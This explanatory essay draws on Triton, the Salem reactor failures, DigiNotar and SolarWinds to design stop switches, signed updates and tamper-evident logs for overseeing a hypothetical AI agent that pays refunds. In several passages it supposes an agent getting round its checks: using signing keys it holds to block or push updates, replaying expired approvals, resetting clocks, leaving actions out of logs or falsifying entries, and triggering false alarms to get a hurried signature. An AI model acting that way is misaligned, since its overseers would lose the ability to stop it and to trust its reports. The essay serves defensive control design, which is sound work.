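HSE's guidance assumes that an operator in a well-designed control room fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. Exceptional care may reduce this to one in 100. The 2003 standard treats certain alarms, such as those that report a dangerous fault in the shutdown system, as part of that system if safety depends on an operator responding to them. These alarms must then be independent of the ordinary control system.

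An automatic trip that closed the tank valve whenever a gas alarm sounded would not have depended on anyone interpreting the alarm. But at La Porte it might have shut the unit down dozens of times during the repair attempts, giving the staff a strong reason to bypass it. The attempts to clear the pipe were releasing gas, so the alarms were genuine, and the plant needed fewer leaks before automation could have helped much. The ticket company would have a similar problem if its engineer received thirty warnings a day about small refund errors and got used to dismissing them.

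### How likely a shutdown is to fail

Engineers usually rate an emergency stop on a machine by its dangerous failures per hour. A plant may need its automatic shutdown less than once a year, so the probability that the shutdown will fail when needed is more useful. Lundteigen and Rausand show how to derive this probability in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*.

In this example, a single channel has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours (λ). A yearly test (τ = 8,760 hours) finds any failure, and a repair then makes the channel as good as new. The probability that the channel has failed is zero right after a test. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost exactly λt when λt is this small. Just before the next test it reaches about λτ, or 0.00876.

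The probability therefore rises in a nearly straight line from zero to 0.00876. An emergency can happen at any time of the year, so the relevant figure is the average height of that line, which is half its final height:

λτ/2 = 0.00438

The channel fails about once in 230 emergencies, within the range for SIL 2. If the reactor overheats once every ten years, the shutdown will fail to stop it about once in 2,300 years.

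A complete shutdown needs the sensor, the logic unit and the valve all to work, so engineers add together their probabilities of failure. An expensive logic unit therefore does little to make the shutdown more reliable if the valve is unreliable.

Now add a second, identical channel, so that either one can trip the plant. The shutdown fails only if both channels have failed. If they fail independently, the probability of this after t hours is (λt)². That curve stays low for most of the year and rises steeply towards the end. Its average is a third of its final height:

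(λτ)²/3 = 0.0000256

This would mean one failure in 39,000 emergencies. But some events, such as a power surge or a mistake in calibrating both sensors, disable both channels at once. Engineers use β for the share of a channel's failures that also disables the other one. They treat these shared failures as a separate part that both channels depend on, and give it the single-channel formula. With β at 10%, the sum is:

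((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2 = 0.00002 + 0.00044 = 0.00046

About 95% of the remaining risk comes from the common causes. The second channel makes the shutdown roughly ten times as reliable, whereas without common causes it would have been about 170 times as reliable. The value of β largely determines what the second channel is worth:

| Failures that disable both channels (β) | Probability of failure on demand | One failure in |
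|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000026 | 39,000 emergencies |
| 2% | 0.00011 | 8,900 |
| 10% | 0.00046 | 2,200 |
| 50% | 0.0022 | 460 |
| 100% | 0.0044 | 230 |

If every failure is shared, the second channel adds nothing.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller formulas, which include the repair time and the faults that automatic checks detect. They still have a separate term for common causes, and with a repair time of eight hours they would give nearly the same figures as those above. The value of β is harder to determine. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) used operating experience to estimate it and to write checklists for different types of equipment. This is better than guessing, but it can only cover causes that have already occurred.

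More frequent tests help against both kinds of hidden fault. A single channel tested monthly has a failure probability of 0.00037, slightly lower than that of two channels tested yearly with a β of 10%. But that figure assumes that testing takes no time. If each monthly test takes an hour and the plant keeps running with the channel bypassed, the bypass adds 0.0014 to the failure probability and cancels the advantage.

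Long repairs can raise the probability of failure even more. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the effect of finding a fault in one of two independent channels and running the plant for a month with both disconnected. Averaged over all years, including the many without a fault, this adds 0.00146 to the probability of failure, more than fifty times the 0.0000256 from hidden faults. The safest choice is to stop the reactor during the repair. If that's impossible, the plant should at least leave the good channel connected.

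### What two protections have in common

Plants tend to look for physical common causes of failure. Under the 2003 standard, for example, designers should consider whether the same dirty fluid could block both a relief valve and a sensor. They should also consider independence, physical separation and diversity, which means using different technology for different protections. HSE applies the same concern to management and expects a plant whose protections share maintenance procedures or personnel to explain how they are still independent.

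Suppose the reactor has one trip for high temperature and another for high pressure. They have different sensors, logic units from different manufacturers and separate valves. β might be very low for corrosion or electrical faults. But the engineers program both trips from one computer, with one administrator account. If somebody uses that account to install a faulty update on both logic units, both trips can fail at once. β can be as high as 100% for such failures, even though the logic units come from different manufacturers.

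Such failures matter even if they are rare. If an update disables both trips once in 50 years and nobody notices until the yearly test, on average half a year later, both trips are out of action 1% of the time. That is about twenty times the 0.00046 calculated for two channels with a β of 10%. A proof test straight after every update would remove most of this risk, provided that whoever installed the update doesn't also run the test and record the result, as the ticket company's agent does.

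The calculation also suits software less well than valves. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* points out that the average in IEC 61508 measures how often equipment is unavailable and is mainly suited to hardware, with its tests and repairs. For software, the chapter considers a model in which the probability of failure is the same at every demand. A program doesn't wear out between tests. If it fails whenever the temperature and the pressure rise together, it will do so from the first day, and a yearly test that raises them one at a time will never reveal the fault.

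None of these formulas covers deliberate failures. A probability of 0.00438 means that the channel is out of action for an average of 38 hours a year, and the calculation assumes that emergencies are no more likely during those hours than at other times. If somebody disables the shutdown system and then overheats the reactor, the probability that the system fails is close to one.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements on common-cause failures, according to IEC. IEC refers readers to a separate technical report for coordinating safety with security, which includes protection against deliberate interference.

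Restricting access is a more direct remedy. HSE suggests that plants consider protecting the safety functions from unauthorised changes and limiting remote diagnostic systems to monitoring. Under the same restriction, an AI agent could read the shutdown system's measurements and report a sensor that seems to be drifting, but a person with a separate account would make any change. The plant would lose some convenience, particularly at night. But the danger from a shared programming route is real. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware called Triton that was built to reprogram the safety controllers.

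## Control of updates: the Triton attack of 2017 and signed software

The 2017 Triton attack reached the safety controllers of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. A safety controller runs the program that automatically shuts down a plant in an emergency, so anyone who can rewrite that program can decide whether the plant shuts down. The ticket company's agent has the same kind of control because it can update the stop software.

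### Two unexplained shutdowns

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), the intruders had entered the company's office network by May 2017. From there they reached the computers that engineers used to program the safety controllers. On 2 June, one controller tripped and halted operations. Specialists from Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, tested it on site and in their laboratory but found nothing very unusual, E&E News reported. They attributed the trip to a mechanical failure. The plant restarted after a week, with the intruders still in its network.

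On the evening of 4 August, six controllers tripped. The control room staff had seen nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time investigators looked further and found the malware. The plant stayed down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

The intruders had revealed themselves by mistake. Each controller has several processors that run the same program and check one another, and on 4 August that check failed. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the resulting shutdown to bugs in the malware. According to an indictment summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute and his accomplices designed Triton to make the safety systems behave unsafely while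 appearing to work normally. This is only an allegation, but the FBI also holds the institute responsible.

The controllers failed safe, but the check compared the processors only with one another, not with an approved program, so malware without the bugs would presumably have passed it.

A manual control that bypasses the logic unit would still have worked. But the operators would first have had to notice the danger even though the shutdown system appeared normal.

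The June shutdown also shows a weakness of manual reset. People examined the system before they restarted it, as the safety rules intend, but they were looking for a broken part. If the ticket company's engineer stops the agent, finds that the server is working properly and starts the agent again, she has followed the procedure without learning anything about the refunds.

### The key on the controller

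Controllers of this type have a switch that a person turns with a physical key. In the Run position, the controller runs its program and accepts no changes to it. In the Program position, engineers can load a new program from another computer. Software elsewhere in the plant can't turn the key, so somebody has to do it at the controller before anyone can rewrite the shutdown program.

Dragos, an industrial security company, reports in *TRISIS Malware* (2017) that the key at Petro Rabigh was in the Program position during normal operation. E&E News found that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in this position. Dragos concludes that the Run position would have made manipulation much less likely. The intruders would still have been in the network and might have disturbed the ordinary control system, but the shutdown system would have been there to deal with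 the consequences.

Darknet Diaries, a podcast about computer crime, suggests the mistake happened because the controllers were a ten-minute walk from the control room. An engineer who expected to make another change the next day could avoid that walk by leaving the key where it was.

If people can change a stop device's program over a network, its independence is limited by how secure their route to it is. Petro Rabigh's shutdown system had its own controllers, in line with the separation that IEC 61511 requires. But with the key in the Program position, a route led from the internet through the office network and an engineer's computer to the program that controls when the plant shuts down, so the plant's protection depended on every firewall and password along the way.

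ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, an advisory from the US government's team for industrial control security, tells plants to lock the controllers in cabinets and never leave their key switches in the Program position. Operators' screens should show an alarm whenever a switch is in that position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that staff should remove the key and keep it somewhere secure.

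The alarm would be more reliable if a separate wire ran from the switch to a lamp, because an intruder who controls the operators' screens can hide a message on them. A switch that releases its key only in the Run position would be better still, because an engineer would have to block changes to the controller before returning the key. Buyers also need to know whether the switch physically blocks changes or the controller's software only reads its position, in which case a flaw in that software could defeat the switch.

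Putting the shutdown system on a separate network gives further protection, because engineers then have to go to the safety workstation in person to change the program. That seems tolerable, since safety programs should change much less often than ordinary ones. According to Dragos, many plants instead connect the shutdown system to the same network as the ordinary control system, which saves wiring and puts the shutdown system's readings on the operators' usual screens. The FBI recommends a one-way gateway, which lets readings out but nothing in.

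The ticket company has no controller cabinet. If its stop software runs on a rented server, the nearest equivalent to a key switch is a separate account for which the agent has no credentials. This is weaker, since anyone with the right password can still change the software from anywhere. Running the stop software on the company's own small computer, with a write-protection switch, in a locked cupboard would be closer to a key switch.

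### Updates that need outside approval

A company that doesn't want to send somebody to the cupboard for every update can leave the network route open and have the device refuse any software that people outside the system haven't approved. The Update Framework, a specification begun in 2009, describes how to do this. According to its list of milestones, a version for vehicles became an industry standard in 2019, and the Python Software Foundation live-streamed a ceremony in 2020 to generate keys for its software library.

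The method depends on digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can calculate from a file, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If someone changes a single letter of the file, the signature no longer matches. To keep the signed files short, signers sign a list containing the software's hash (a kind of fingerprint calculated from the software) instead of the software itself.

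The framework divides the signing among four roles:

| Role | What its holders sign | Key storage |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline |
| Targets | The list of approved files, with their hashes and sizes | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current target lists | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot | Online, because a program signs often |

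The device leaves the factory with a trusted root list. At each update it first looks for a newer root list, then checks the timestamp, the snapshot and the list of approved files in turn. It then downloads the software and compares its hash with the approved one. Someone who steals the timestamp key, which is the easiest to steal, still can't get new software approved.

Signatures alone would not stop an agent from installing old software. Suppose last year's stop program ignored commands longer than 64 characters, and the signers have since approved a corrected one. The old program's signatures are still valid. The framework numbers the lists, and the device refuses any list with a lower number than the one it already has. The company itself may want to return to older code, although this can make a fault worse. The signers then have to approve a new, higher-numbered list that names the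 old file.

An agent could also keep the device on an old version by never showing it the new list. Expiry dates are meant to reveal this. The Update Framework's *Security* page gives the principle that trust should expire if nobody renews it. Suppose the timestamp expires after a day and the snapshot after a week. If the agent controls the network connection and keeps delivering Monday's files, the device finds on Tuesday that the timestamp has expired and reports a possible attack. If the agent also holds the timestamp key, it can renew the old timestamp every day, and the device detects nothing until the snapshot expires. So the agent shouldn't hold even this key, although the specification rightly classes its theft as a minimal risk to ordinary users.

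The expiry dates matter more when an agent runs a company's network, because the agent already controls the connection that an outsider would have to control for weeks. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls the regular re-signing by far the most controversial part of the framework and the threat it addresses "pretty narrow". That view is reasonable for an ordinary application, where the attacker is an outsider.

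The agent's other jobs can weaken these checks. If it administers the device, it can set the clock back so that nothing seems to have expired. (The specification lists wrong clocks as an open question, but only because many users' clocks are wrong by accident.) If it restores the device from a backup, the device loses its record of the latest version number. The specification also leaves error handling to the surrounding update system. The agent runs that system at the ticket company, so error warnings must also go to a person.

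Even if all of this works, an expired approval doesn't stop software that is already running. When a check fails, the device abandons the update, reports the failure and carries on with the software it has. The ticket company's agent could keep paying refunds for months on software whose approval had expired. To stop it, the company would need to make each payment depend on a permission, such as Nitzberg's message every minute. If the stop program's own approval expires, the safe response is to stop the agent, because switching off only the stop program would leave the agent running without a stop.

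### Three signatures out of five

Each role can have several keys and a threshold, which is the number of keys that must sign. Suppose the ticket company protects its stop software with five keys and a threshold of three. Three engineers hold one key each. The agent holds the other two, because it builds and tests the software and the company wanted a signature for each step.

Every update needs three signatures, but the agent can supply two of them, so it needs only one engineer to sign. The specification requires the device to count each key only once, however many times that key is used. This doesn't help here, because the device can't detect that two keys have the same holder.

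Now the agent proposes an update that would disable the stop, whether by mistake or otherwise. Assume that each engineer has a 5% chance of missing the problem and signing. The probability that at least one of the three signs is

1 − 0.95³ = 14%

If five people held the five keys, three of them would have to miss the problem, and the probability would be about 0.1%.

If the threshold were raised to four, the agent would need two of the three engineers to sign, which lowers the probability to 0.7%. But the engineers have only three keys between them, so they could no longer install anything without the agent's signature, including a repair to the stop software. With the original threshold, they can overrule the agent only if all three sign, so the agent has a veto whenever one of them is away.

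| Arrangement | Signatures the agent needs from people | Chance that the bad update passes | Signatures people need to update without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds two of five keys, threshold three | One of three | 14% | Three of three |
| Agent holds two of five keys, threshold four | Two of three | 0.7% | Impossible |
| People hold all five keys, threshold three | Three of five | 0.1% | Three of five |

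If the threshold is *m* and the system holds *a* of the *n* keys, it needs *m* − *a* outside signatures to install an update. People can install an update without its signatures only if *n* − *a* is at least *m*. Each key the system holds reduces both the number of outside signatures it needs and the number people can supply without it, so it should hold none. If the company wants proof that the agent has run its tests, the company can ask for a separate signature that doesn't count towards the threshold.

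The 0.1% figure holds only if the five people make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same summary of the update, written by the agent, that summary can mislead all of them. In the extreme case, where either all of them miss the problem or none does, the probability is 5% again, whatever the threshold. This is a common-cause failure like those in the process plant. At least some of the signers should read the code or test the update on a separate machine.

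The same count matters even more for the root role, whose holders decide which keys are valid. A new root list needs enough signatures to satisfy both the old list's rules and its own. This prevents an agent with too few root keys from appointing itself to other roles, but if it ever gets enough of them, it can take over every role.

A threshold also depends on the program that checks it. *GO-2026-4349* (2026), added to the Go Vulnerability Database in February 2026, reports that one implementation of The Update Framework did not properly validate the threshold when one role had delegated part of its authority to another. Version 2.3.1 fixes this flaw. The agent must not be able to replace the checking program or its root list, because it would then not need any signatures.

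### Genuine signatures on altered software

A signature shows who approved a file, but not whether the file contains what the signers think it does. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a build server turns it into the file that computers run. Few people can tell from that file whether the server translated the source code accurately.

In 2020, intruders altered Orion, a program from the American software company SolarWinds that helps organisations, including much of the US government, to manage their networks. They got into the company's build server and had one source file replaced with an altered version during the build, according to *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, one of the investigating companies. They had practised by putting harmless test code in an October 2019 update, according to Krebs on Security (2021). SolarWinds signed the altered program and distributed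 it through its normal update process.

*Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, by Pearce at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that customers received the malicious SolarWinds file from March 2020 and that the security company FireEye exposed it on 13 December. For about nine months, the signature correctly showed every customer who checked it that the file came from SolarWinds.

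The Department of Justice alleges that Russian intelligence officers hid malware in legitimate updates for industrial control systems between 2012 and 2014, years before the SolarWinds attack. By its own account, SolarWinds used a build process that was common in the software industry.

More signatures would not have helped, because every signer would have relied on the same build server. Five signers could each have read the source code, found it clean and signed the file from that server, and all five would have signed the altered program. At the ticket company, the agent runs the build server.

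Reproducible builds address this problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file, according to the glossary entry *Reproducible Build* from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security. Each signer can then build the program on a different computer and sign only if the hash matches the official one. A file altered on SolarWinds' build server would have had a different hash from one built elsewhere from the clean source. To get past three such signers, an intruder would have to alter three separate builds in exactly the same way.

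This is difficult because many builds leave traces of the machine that made them, such as folder names or file dates. These differences are harmless, but they change the hash, so comparing hashes can't reveal a harmful one. Developers have to remove them one by one. The developers of the programming language Go have managed this. They repeat their builds every night, and *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that Andrew Ayer, working independently, checked more than 2,672 builds of the Go tools and found that every one matched. Programs that also include C code remain difficult to reproduce because the C tools on each machine affect the result.

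When builds of a stop device's software differ, it is safer to install nothing until somebody has explained the difference than to trust the version that most builders obtained.

Matching builds can all contain the same flaw. If the agent wrote a flaw into the source code, every honest builder will reproduce it. If all the builders use the same faulty build tools, they will produce the same faulty file. Somebody has to read the source, which is realistic only if the stop software is short. A program that only withdraws a payment credential might take up a few pages. The AI model itself is much harder to check by rebuilding, since repeating its training can cost millions of dollars and usually doesn't produce identical numbers.

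### The price of a stop that is hard to change

Barriers against bad updates also delay good ones. Schneider Electric fixed the weakness in the controllers with a new version in June 2018, ten months after the second shutdown at Petro Rabigh. In March 2022 the FBI warned that plants were still using older versions. A safety controller can't restart overnight like an office computer, and changing it may require retesting the whole shutdown system, so a known flaw in a stop device can remain for years.

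The key switch adds perhaps a ten-minute walk to this delay, but signatures can add more. Suppose the ticket company discovers at night that its stop software has a serious flaw, and each signer has a 70% chance of responding within an hour. If five people hold the keys, at least three respond in 84% of cases. If the agent holds two of the five keys and the company no longer trusts it, all three engineers must respond, which happens in only 34% of cases.

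Lowering the threshold to two of five people would raise the 84% to 97%. But with the same 5% error rate, the chance of approving a bad update would rise about twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2.3%. Companies may also be tempted to let a single person approve urgent repairs. The agent that reports the fault would then help decide what counts as urgent, and it could raise a false alarm at three in the morning to get a tired engineer to sign.

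A better arrangement requires several people to approve a change to the stop software but lets one person stop the agent. If someone finds a flaw in the software while the signers are asleep, the engineer on duty can stop the agent at once, provided the flaw leaves her a way to do so, such as asking the bank to block refunds. The repair can then wait until morning. Customers have to wait overnight for automatic refunds, but nobody has to approve a change to the stop software in a hurry.

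## Control of logs: the Salem reactor in 1983 and DigiNotar in 2011

When the engineer comes back in the morning, she has to find out whether the stop worked before anyone restarts the agent. The obvious place to look is the log, which could mislead her if she misreads it or if it has been falsified but looks normal. In 1983, staff at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey misread a computer printout and restarted a reactor whose automatic shutdown was broken. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch internet security company, controlled the servers that stored the logs, and investigators could never establish everything the intruder had done.

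### 3.6 seconds at Salem

On 22 February 1983, operators were starting up one of Salem's two reactors when part of the plant's electricity supply failed. The reactor was at 20% of full power, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. The operators lost control of the water supply to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Many alarms went off and the normal lighting failed. The supervisor ordered a manual shutdown. An operator accidentally pulled the handle off the shutdown switch, put it back and turned it, and the reactor shut down.

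By then the protection system had already sent an automatic shutdown signal, because the water level in a steam generator was too low. Two circuit breakers should have opened in response, and either one could have shut the reactor down, but both stayed closed until the operator turned the handle 3.6 seconds after the signal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1983) gave this figure when answering questions from Senator Joseph Biden. The Commission thought the other alarms and the trouble with the switch might explain why the operators noticed nothing.

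The plant's computer had recorded the events with their times, but staff later checked the printout only for the order of events. The breakers had opened after the automatic signal, so staff concluded that the automatic shutdown had worked. A healthy breaker opens within a fraction of a second, so the 3.6-second delay should have made them suspicious. A manager approved the restart on the afternoon of 23 February.

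Two days later the water level fell too low again, at 12% power, and again neither breaker opened. The operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds after the signal, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee Event Report* (1983). The control panel had shown that the protection system had signalled for a shutdown, but the operators neither understood nor trusted this indication, writes Dircks (1983) in *Salem Restart Status Report*. They had some reason for doubt, as tests showed that a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could set off the alarm, and make the computer print that the reactor had tripped, without opening the breakers.

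On 26 February, after questions from the commission's inspectors, staff looked at the first printout again and noticed the delay. By the commission's count, the reactor had run for three more days with an unreliable protection system. Both failures were harmless because the reactor was at low power. At full power, with the whole water supply lost, operators at a typical plant of this design would have had about a minute and a half to act before the pressure could have damaged valves needed for emergency cooling.

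The manual shutdown worked because each breaker had two devices that could open it. One released a latch when its current stopped, which is fail-safe only if the latch can still move. The other, the shunt, needed current to open the breaker. The automatic signal acted only on the latches, which had stuck, while the operator's switch acted on both devices. Dircks gives wear as the most probable cause of the sticking, made worse by a lack of lubrication. Nobody had done preventive maintenance on the breakers since their installation.

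There had been warnings at Salem's other reactor, where one breaker failed in August 1982 and one in January 1983. Yet the two breakers that failed on 22 February had both worked properly two days earlier. The commission's staff had assumed that a reactor's shutdown system fails about three times in 100,000 demands. If such failures were independent, two in a row would happen about once in a billion pairs of demands. But nobody had repaired the breakers between the two failures, so the second was hardly surprising.

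### Reviewing the stop as well as the fault

NUREG-1000, a study by Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff of the wider lessons from Salem, recommended adding a shutdown system of a different type to reactors of this make. According to the commission's notes of a meeting about the study, W. Kerr objected, asking how this fix matched a failure that the study itself blamed on poor maintenance and management. His question is fair because, although a different device would have helped against stuck latches, staff could still misread a printout.

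The Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed the misreading in a letter to all operators of American reactors, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). (ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically.) The letter calls for a review after every unscheduled shutdown, so that a plant fully understands why the reactor shut down and how its safety equipment responded before restarting. Salem's procedures had not explicitly required anyone to examine the timing of events. The letter also covers whether plants can collect the data for these reviews, and it warns that some may have to change their recorders or computers.

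The commission proposed an $850,000 penalty for Salem's owner and let the plant restart. One commissioner, Gilinsky, did not share his colleagues' confidence that they had found and resolved the underlying causes.

The ticket company needs the same kind of review. Suppose the engineer sends the stop command at 21:04 and the last refund goes out at 21:09. The command may have worked slowly, or, if the bank happened to start maintenance at 21:09, it may not have worked at all, in which case refunds will resume when the maintenance ends. A reviewer should compare the times of the command, the bank's withdrawal of the credential and the last refund, using clocks that the agent can't set.

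### Logs on the intruder's servers

Salem's worn breakers could not alter the printout, but DigiNotar's logs were open to tampering. DigiNotar issued certificates, which are signed files confirming that a public key belongs to a particular website. When a browser opens google.com, it uses the site's certificate to check that it has reached Google. Someone who has a false certificate and can redirect a user's traffic can pose as Google and read the user's email.

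*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the attack. The intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the network with the certificate servers on 1 July. The intruder issued the first false certificates, 283 in all, on 10 July. Somebody later used a false certificate for google.com to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

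DigiNotar discovered false certificates on 19 July, revoked the ones it could find, and by the end of the month believed it had the incident under control, but it had missed the Google certificate. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning. DigiNotar searched its management software for the certificate's serial number and found nothing. Investigators later recovered the number from a deleted database file.

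Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates at DigiNotar but could not verify the total. The intruder had gained full administrator rights on all eight certificate servers, which also ran the logging program. The investigators therefore treated suspicious log entries as inconclusive evidence and gave no weight to the absence of such entries.

The log on the server that issued certificates for the Dutch government contained nothing unusual except a gap from 2:13 to 10:12 a.m. on 2 July, and nobody knows what happened during that time. A cached web page on the server shows that the intruder had been using the server 25 minutes before the gap began.

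The surviving entries contained the name on each certificate but not its serial number, which DigiNotar needed to revoke it. The investigators found no certificate for 198 entries about false certificates. They also found 236 serial numbers with no obvious connection to any entry or certificate.

The log files were signed, and all but two passed the certificate software's own check. However, Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe how the intruder might have copied the database and the logs, issued some certificates and then restored the copy. The restored log would have had no record of those certificates, but it would presumably have passed the check too, because everything in it was genuine.

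Only DigiNotar's certificate service for payment terminals in shops escaped suspicion. The intruder had also taken over that service's server, but signing a certificate required a private key in a separate device, and somebody had to insert a smartcard to activate the key. DigiNotar said the card for the payment terminals had been in a vault throughout, in which case the intruder could not have used that key. Most of the other services' keys were left active so that lists of revoked certificates could be published automatically, and the company had no record of when anyone had inserted a card for those services. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

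### Chaining the entries together

In a tamper-evident log, someone outside the system can detect any later change or deletion. The simplest kind is a hash chain. The logging program calculates a hash of the first entry, joins that hash to the second entry, hashes the two together, and carries on in the same way:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

If someone changes the first entry from a refund of €80 to one of €8, h₁ changes, and therefore so do h₂ and h₃. Anyone who noted h₃ yesterday can recalculate the chain today and find that the result no longer matches. Deleting an entry or swapping two has the same effect.

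The protection comes from the copy of h₃ that somebody else recorded. Whoever controls the log can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, which takes an ordinary computer about a second for a million entries. The new chain is consistent, so checking it alone would not reveal the change. If the hashes had stayed on DigiNotar's own servers, chaining the entries would have added very little protection.

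A chain is also clumsy for checking a single entry. Suppose the log has 1,048,576 entries, and the bank, which holds the latest hash, wants to check that the first refund is among them. It has to recalculate the whole chain, which requires all 1,048,575 later entries, including those about other people's journeys.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the program first hashes each entry. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating this leaves two and then one, called the root. A change to any entry changes the root.

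Suppose the bank has the root and wants to check that entry 3 is in the log. It needs a proof of inclusion, which here consists of three hashes:

1. The bank hashes entry 3, joins the result to the hash of entry 4, and hashes them together. It now has the hash for entries 3 and 4.
2. It combines this with the hash for entries 1 and 2, which gives the hash for entries 1 to 4.
3. It combines that with the hash for entries 5 to 8 and compares the result with the root.

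If the two match, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the bank has it. To cheat, someone would have to find a different entry that leads to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern hash function.

Each step doubles the number of entries covered, so the proof needs one hash for each doubling from a single entry to the whole log. The proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

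| Entries in the log | Later entries needed to check the first one in a chain | Hashes needed in a Merkle tree | Size of the hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,823 | 30 | 960 bytes |

A proof of consistency shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the bank noted the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The old root combined the hash for entries 1 to 4 with the hash for entries 5 and 6. The logging program sends the bank those two hashes and the hash for entries 7 and 8. The bank recalculates the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If the results match the root it noted and the log's current root, nobody has changed the first six entries. For a log that has grown to 1,048,576 entries, such a proof needs at most 21 hashes.

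This would expose a restored backup, provided that somebody outside had seen a root from after the backup was made. If the log had 1,200 entries yesterday and has 1,000 today, nobody can prove that it has only grown.

Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google began designing in 2011, records certificates in public logs built with Merkle trees. Companies like DigiNotar submit each new certificate to these logs. Other organisations run many of the logs. A log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within a day. Chrome has required these promises for new certificates since 2018, and some other browsers have similar rules. Website owners can search the logs for certificates issued in their names.

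Under this system, the intruder would have had to either publish the false Google certificate in a public log, where Google could have found it within a day or so, or use one that Chrome would reject. In 2011, detection took seven weeks and depended on an alert user. Publishing a false certificate does little good if nobody reads the log, as with Salem's printout on 23 February.

### Entries that are missing or false from the start

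A Merkle tree protects only the entries that are put into it. If the ticket company's agent pays a refund and never logs it, the tree shows no gap, because the refund was never hashed. If the agent logs "stopped at 21:04" and keeps running, an auditor can use 20 hashes to confirm that the entry is in the log, but not that the agent stopped.

It is harder for an agent to leave an action out of the log if the action takes effect only after somebody else has logged it. The bank could refuse any refund that arrives without proof that it was recorded in a log the agent doesn't run. The bank would have to agree to this, and refunds would stop whenever the log was unavailable.

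DigiNotar adopted its own fail-closed rule on 1 September 2011. Until then, when a browser checked whether a certificate was still valid, DigiNotar's server could return "good" even for a serial number it had no record of, as the standard allowed. On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar set the server to return "revoked" for any serial number missing from the back-office records. This blocked false certificates that the investigators hadn't found, without anyone having to reconstruct the logs. It could not block a false certificate that reused a genuine serial number, and it may have been possible to create one.

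None of this prevents false entries. The agent can log a refund with the reason "train cancelled" when the train ran on time, and the bank will still find a valid proof of inclusion. To catch this, somebody has to compare the entry with the railway's own records. A similar comparison uncovered the DigiNotar attack, when an automatic test matched the certificates on the servers against the back-office records and found some that had no record.

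### Witnesses, gaps and separate sensors

A witness is an outside party that keeps a log's latest root. When the log grows, the witness asks for proof that the new root is consistent with the one it has, and signs the new root only if the proof is correct. It needs to store only one hash and the number of entries, and it never sees the entries. The ticket company could therefore ask a competitor or a university to be a witness without revealing anything about its customers.

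With several witnesses, the agent can't easily show one version of the log to the auditor and another to the bank. Suppose there are five witnesses and a root needs three signatures. Two conflicting versions would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness won't do. If a root needed only two signatures, two witnesses could sign one version and two more could sign the other, without any of them noticing. As with the keys for software updates, the agent must not run any of the witnesses.

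Witnesses protect an entry only once they sign a root that includes it. If they sign on the hour, the agent can write an entry at 21:05 and remove it at 21:50. A separate logging server reduces this problem if it receives each entry immediately. Hoogstraaten and colleagues suggest putting such a server behind a one-way gateway. The agent could then send entries to the server but not change or delete them there.

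The receiving server should also raise an alarm when a log stops sending messages. Every log would have to send a numbered message once a minute, even if nothing had happened. DigiNotar's government server stopped logging at 2:13 a.m. on 2 July, so this check could have alerted somebody by 2:15, eight days before the first false certificate was issued.

There would also be false alarms, because DigiNotar's software started a new log file after every reboot. The company would have had to announce planned reboots in advance, or its staff might have learned to ignore the alarms, as the workers at La Porte did. The checks themselves also need monitoring. DigiNotar's daily comparison with the back-office records had not been working. The comparison found the false certificates on 19 July, when somebody repaired it, nine days after the intruder issued the first ones.

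An intruder with full control of a server can keep sending the numbered messages and leave out everything else. Only a sensor that the system doesn't run can detect this. When Fox-IT arrived at DigiNotar on 30 August, one of its first steps was to install its own sensor between the company's network and the internet, to see whether the intruder was still active. The sensor stored all the traffic, and a person was always on call to examine anything suspicious.

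A sensor's position determines what it can miss. DigiNotar had two internet connections at different sites, and a sensor on one would have recorded none of the traffic on the other. The ticket company's bank sees every refund from the company's account, but not the emails in which the agent promises customers vouchers instead.

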